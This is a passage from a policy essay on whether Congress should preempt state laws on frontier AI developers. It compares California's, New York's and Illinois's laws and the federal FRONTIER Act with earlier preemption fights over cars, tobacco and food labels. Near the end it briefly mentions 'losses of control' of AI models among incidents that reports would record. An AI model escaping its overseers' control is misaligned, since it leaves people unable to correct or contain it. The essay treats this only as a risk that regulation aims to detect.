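Fourteen cases are too few to separate these influences. The cases also aren't independent, since California led in half of them and four involve the same tobacco companies. Many of the conditions also occur together. Appliance standards, for example, had a united industry, copies in several states, affordable technology and a court order in their favor, so nobody can tell which of these were necessary for Congress to act.

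The better-known cases may also make state action look more powerful than it is. Most state laws never become a national issue, and people have little reason to write the history of a rule that no other state copied. Elliott and colleagues, Vogel and Carlson all drew on car emissions in their theories, so the car case is not an independent test of those theories.

No one can observe what Congress would have done if the states had waited. For example, it might have done nothing about food labels. Shoppers would then have gone without the disclosure they have now, but states would have remained free to act later.

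Older cases may be a poor guide to how often Congress will act. *Federal Preemption: A Serious Threat* (2004) found that, of all the federal preemptions Congress had ever passed, more than half came after 1969, and that the pace had quickened in the previous decade. By late 2025, Bullock thought polarization had made legislation harder to pass than ever. The newest of the seven statutes dates from December 2019. Congress intervened on cars and appliances in 2025, but only to cancel waivers and standards, which it could do by simple majority.

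## Frontier AI laws tested against the precedents

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers. Members of Congress have tried several times to preempt such laws, but none of their proposals had passed by early December 2026. The conditions that shaped the earlier cases give some idea of how this stalemate could end.

### Three similar state laws

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training). The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

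New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 at about the same time. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the transparency provisions of these two laws and California's as substantially identical. The laws differ mainly in deadlines and oversight. California gives companies 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

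The laws leave companies a lot of freedom. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that describes its safety practices only briefly and in general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. For the Illinois audits, each company pays its own auditor, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding.

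### The federal response since 2025

Before the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove the AI moratorium, its supporters tried to save it by cutting it from ten years to five, exempting general laws and tying it to new broadband grants. In November 2025 congressional Republicans tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The defense bill attempt failed, and on December 11 Trump signed the order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

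The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. It directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers. The commission issued a proposal in July 2026. This preemption theory hardly applies to the three frontier laws, which require companies to disclose and report information, not to change their models' answers.

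On March 20, 2026, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". By June, states were increasingly regulating AI despite the president's warning, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked for a veto.

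Colorado's legislature, by contrast, replaced its 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination while a lawsuit against it was pending. The new law, SB 189, is milder, and businesses found it easier to accept. No other state had copied the 2024 law by September 2025, so Colorado had no allies when it came under pressure. The three frontier states are in a stronger position because they have similar laws to defend.

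The administration's own attitude to AI risk changed in the spring. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to a related model, Fable 5. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public.

On September 29, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These audits would begin before those in Illinois. But the accord leaves state laws in place. Because it is voluntary, it gives the public much less assurance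 than the tobacco settlement, which state attorneys general could enforce in court.

### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined frontier safety rules with provisions on subjects such as education and cybersecurity, and would have frozen state laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years.

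That phrase could cover much more than the frontier laws. Bullock expected courts to consider what a state law does in practice. The Supreme Court did so when it struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses. On that reading, the draft would almost certainly have displaced Colorado's new law and Texas's ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also have displaced state rules that protect children from chatbots, if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

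Massachusetts civil liberties and disability groups urged Trahan to reconsider, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Some conservatives also objected, including Representative Chip Roy of Texas, who called federal preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. Under the bill text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), companies would take on more duties as they grow. Each tier in this table also carries the duties of the tiers above it.

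| Company | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has begun training a model that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance, and report regularly on risks from models used inside the company |
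| Very large frontier developer | Over three years, has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safeguards are adequate |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks and license the verifiers. Companies that break the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable.

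In exchange, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

1. disclosure about catastrophic risks;
2. outside audits and verification of how companies handle those risks;
3. reports to government about safety and security incidents.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that the word "new" does not exempt laws that states have already passed.

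Savings clauses would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, most rules for businesses and people that use AI systems, laws protecting minors, and rules for state governments' own use of AI. State attorneys general could choose to receive federal incident reports and sue companies that break the federal rules. The nutrition-label law similarly lets states enforce its rules but not change them.

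Lori Trahan's office explains in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* that the sponsors narrowed the preemption clause after seven weeks of feedback. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because its preemption went too far, but it supports the July bill. The June draft would have restricted states for three years, while the narrower restrictions in the July bill have no end date.

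The July bill has two further problems. Its ban on state incident reporting covers safety and security incidents involving any AI model, but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. States could therefore lose the power to require reports from smaller developers that the federal law doesn't regulate. The preemption clause would also take effect immediately, while companies would have a year to publish frameworks and begin audits. The 2016 food-label law created a similar but longer gap.

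On November 19 Trahan proposed replacing the ceiling with a federal floor, which would let states keep or pass laws with stronger protections than the federal one. The full text had not appeared by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | Federal rules in return |
|---|---|---|---|
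| House moratorium, May 2025 | Almost any law aimed at AI | Ten years | None |
| Draft Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years | Disclosure, incident reports and verification |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers in three areas | No end date | The same kinds of rule, and emergency orders |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | None that protect people more than the federal law | Text not released | An amended FRONTIER Act |

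### What the midterms change

Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026). They will then decide which AI bills get votes, which should help Trahan's floor. Under Republican control, eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

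Control of Congress does not remove the other obstacles. The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless it passes first, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. A new version would normally need sixty votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has demanded a single national standard. A federal minimum would not meet that demand, because California could still require more.

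A federal floor would not satisfy much of the industry either. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) discusses a separate frontier AI framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and argues that a federal law must be "unifying" and preemptive to help companies and consumers. But a floor might appeal to Republicans like Roy who object to preemption itself. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could still lead to a federal standard. If Congress adopted a floor, the state laws and the federal standard would coexist.

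### One model serves every state

A developer usually trains a model once and offers it everywhere. Training a second version for other states would be very expensive, so a state rule about training would in practice apply to the whole country. Companies can vary a finished product more easily, but the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed that this also has limits.

Disclosure rules spread even more easily. Once a company publishes its safety framework for California, people in every state can read it. This resembles the breach-notice laws, where companies had little to gain from treating residents differently by state.

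Opponents can fairly object that California's legislature can affect AI products in Texas, whose voters did not elect it, much as Vermont's labels affected food packages across the country. After the Supreme Court's decision on California's pork rules, this objection alone probably won't persuade a court to strike down a state law. But it could persuade Congress, which has previously overridden state laws that had effects far beyond the states' own borders.

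### State laws that mostly agree

The three frontier laws are similar to one another, and the closest precedent for this is the fire-safe cigarette laws, which manufacturers could meet in all fifty states with one product. An AI company can probably use much the same framework in California, New York and Illinois, and can meet both reporting deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

Jay Obernolte's office presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork of state regulations (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). That argument is weak for the three laws the bill targets, since they hardly conflict, but it is stronger for state AI laws in general. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. But these bills cover many subjects, and Bullock judged in late 2025 that the vast majority of state AI laws would not meaningfully burden developers.

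CCIA also estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate relies on CCIA's own assumptions and does not measure what the frontier laws cost.

The better argument for a uniform standard is that future state laws may diverge. State privacy laws began with a shared model and diverged as states amended them. Illinois's audit requirement already goes beyond California's law, and New York's financial regulator has some power to write detailed rules. Food companies may likewise have worried more about future state labeling rules than about Vermont's.

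Agreement among the states could also make federal legislation easier to write. Manufacturers of fluorescent lamp ballasts had little to lose from a national standard that matched the states' standards, and companies that already comply with SB 53 may think the same of a similar federal law.

### Disclosure without a measurable limit

The three laws require companies to write down their own risk limits, follow their own procedures and disclose certain facts, but none sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be. In this respect they resemble breach-notice and food-labeling rules more than car exhaust limits. The figure of 10²⁶ operations in the FRONTIER Act only determines which companies the bill covers.

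A disclosure law is easier to pass than a numerical limit because legislators do not have to choose a safe level, but it is also easier to weaken without people noticing. Anyone can see when a government loosens a limit in grams per mile. Someone comparing two versions of an AI framework requirement has to judge whether companies will reveal anything useful, and the xAI example shows that a company can comply while revealing little. When Congress allowed QR codes in place of Vermont's printed labels, it likewise kept disclosure but made the information harder to find.

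The FRONTIER Act would go further than the state laws by having a licensed verifier judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. They would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. But two competent verifiers could easily disagree, because neither could measure this the way an inspector measures carbon monoxide.

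Without a common measure, governments also have difficulty building on each other's work. California and the EPA could take turns tightening the same numerical limit. A state that wants better AI safety practices can ask for more disclosure or stricter audits, but it cannot yet require developers to halve catastrophic risk. As researchers develop better tests, the verifiers' methods may become the basis for actual limits.

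### No state air board for AI

California could lead on cars because its Air Resources Board had engineers, laboratories and decades of experience. No state has a comparable agency for AI. New York has given oversight of frontier AI to its financial regulator, and the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write rules for its audits.

The closest precedent is the group of states that had to wait for California's Energy Commission to tighten appliance standards in the early 1980s, but AI regulation has no equivalent of that commission.

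Bullock sees this as a main reason for a federal law, arguing that Illinois cannot competently run a complex audit program for technology companies in other states, while the Commerce Department has long experience writing technical rules. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body. California also has less of an information advantage over the federal government than it had on cars, because both governments depend heavily on what AI companies tell them.

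Federal expertise is useful only if officials want to use it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns. The Energy Department had the expertise in 1982 when it decided that household appliances needed no standards. The FRONTIER Act guards somewhat against a repeat by giving the Commerce Department 180 days to write its main rules and listing what every framework must cover. A reluctant department could still set low minimum requirements, and states could not raise them if the bill remained a ceiling on state rules.

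### Did state laws bring a standard or invite a ceiling?

Supporters of the state-first strategy can point to the June federal draft, where Bullock found passages copied almost word for word from SB 53. Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium, but a year later he was sponsoring mandatory audits and incident reports. On this account, the states gave Congress a tested model, and their laws gave opponents of regulation a reason to bargain. The Senate's 99–1 vote then showed that preemption would require something in return, as the failure of the voluntary food-label bill had in 2016. Each major proposal since the moratorium would preempt a narrower range of state laws than the one before.

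Critics of the strategy can point to the same bill. Trahan's office wrote that the bill's preemption clause targeted the three state laws. Developers already comply with SB 53, so similar federal duties would add fairly little to their work, while a permanent ceiling would protect them from anything stricter California might pass later. Cigarette makers made a similar bargain in 1965, when they accepted a mild warning and escaped state rules. Bullock notes that the frontier laws were meant as a foundation for later ones. If a ceiling stopped that process, the states would have used their influence on the easiest rules and lost the power to write the harder ones. The June draft also threatened unrelated laws, including one in California that makes companies summarize their training data.

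In each account, the state laws had a lot of influence, but Trahan wrote that Mythos's cyber capabilities had motivated her to support the June draft. Events might have pushed Congress toward frontier rules even if no state had acted. The most plausible explanation is that Mythos made a federal law seem urgent and that the states had already written much of the text.

The critics' comparison with cigarettes is also incomplete. The 1965 warning was weaker than the one it displaced, but the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than the state laws in several respects, with licensed verifiers and emergency powers that no state has. As introduced, it looks more like the appliance bargain of 1987, a fairly strict federal rule that ended state power. The main loss would be the states' ability to improve on the federal rule. So far the record favors the supporters, because the most recent proposal would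 still let states go further. But that proposal has no published text, and its sponsors may have to give up that provision to win sixty senators.

### A Clean Air Act waiver for AI?

Congress could also compromise between a floor and a ceiling. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) includes waivers among the ways to share authority over AI between Washington and the states. The FRONTIER Act has no waiver provision.

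A law modeled closely on the Clean Air Act would bar most state rules on frontier AI but let California, which acted first, seek permission to go further. Other states could then adopt California's rules word for word. Companies would never face more than two sets of requirements, and California could still try out stricter rules. This model is attractive because it preserves the exchange between California and the federal government that improved car standards for decades.

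The arrangement would not transfer easily to AI. Carmakers could build one car for California and another for the rest of the country, so states that did not want California's standards could keep the federal ones. AI companies would often have to apply California's rules to a single model used nationwide, so California's exception would in effect set the rules for every state. Members of Congress from other states would have good reason to object.

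California would also have to explain why it needed special treatment. Los Angeles had unusually bad smog, but a cyberattack or a biological weapon developed with AI could harm people anywhere. EPA refused California's first greenhouse-gas waiver in 2008 for much the same reason. California could answer that many frontier developers are based there, which gives it a special interest in their employees and in security at their offices. That would support whistleblower rules better than it would support audits of how a model behaves in other states.

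A federal official would then have to decide whether California's rules were at least as protective as the national ones. EPA can compare car emissions in grams per mile, although even that led to disputes, but there is no similar unit for comparing two disclosure rules. Delay would also matter more for AI than for cars. California waited six years for permission to enforce its rule on onboard diagnostics, and an AI rule would probably be obsolete after that long. Since 2025, Congress has also shown that it can cancel a waiver by simple majority.

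Congress could avoid some of these problems by listing in the statute the subjects on which California may go further, so the state would not need permission each time. But for advocates of state authority, Trahan's floor would achieve more with less procedure. A waiver makes sense mainly as a fallback if the industry rejects a floor and Democrats reject a ceiling.

### Where the analogies fail

AI is changing faster than any of the earlier products did. Federal limits for cars usually lagged behind California's by a few years, but cars changed little in that time. The FRONTIER Act's system of verifiers could take two years to produce its first report. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write licensing rules. Once it licensed the first verifier, very large developers would have a year to hire one, and the verifier would then have up to six months to report. By then the companies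 would probably have replaced the models that prompted the bill.

The bill also lets officials raise its computing and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, some of those models could fall outside the law until Congress amends it. States can legislate faster than Congress, and so far they have, which is a reason to let them add to a federal law. But a state can also lock in an early mistake, and if its rule applies to a model released nationwide, that mistake affects everyone.

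National security played little part in the earlier cases, such as rules on refrigerators and food labels, but a frontier AI model might help an enemy attack the power grid. Intelligence agencies hold information about foreign threats that no state regulator will see, and only the federal government can control exports. Nuclear power may be a better comparison here, since states have a say on its economics but not on its safety.

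The June order against Anthropic also gave AI companies a reason unrelated to state laws to want federal legislation. The Commerce Department acted under powers designed for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established way to contest the decision beforehand. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could get a hearing within weeks, and federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's procedure. Carmakers and food companies went to Congress to avoid state regulation, but AI companies may also want protection from the federal government and might accept a federal floor to get it.

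The hardest difference to overcome is that most of the harms from frontier AI have not happened yet. Researchers could measure smog and count deaths from cigarette fires, yet they still disagree about how much fire-safe cigarettes helped. The FRONTIER Act concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A year without such an incident would be weak evidence that the rules worked, because there might have been none without them.

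Incident reports could eventually provide better evidence by recording thefts of model weights, losses of control and other failures short of disaster. But the state laws are too new to have produced many reports, and under the FRONTIER Act the first federal summary could reach Congress as late as January 2028. Legislators will probably have to choose between a floor and a ceiling before they can tell whether either set of rules makes AI safer.
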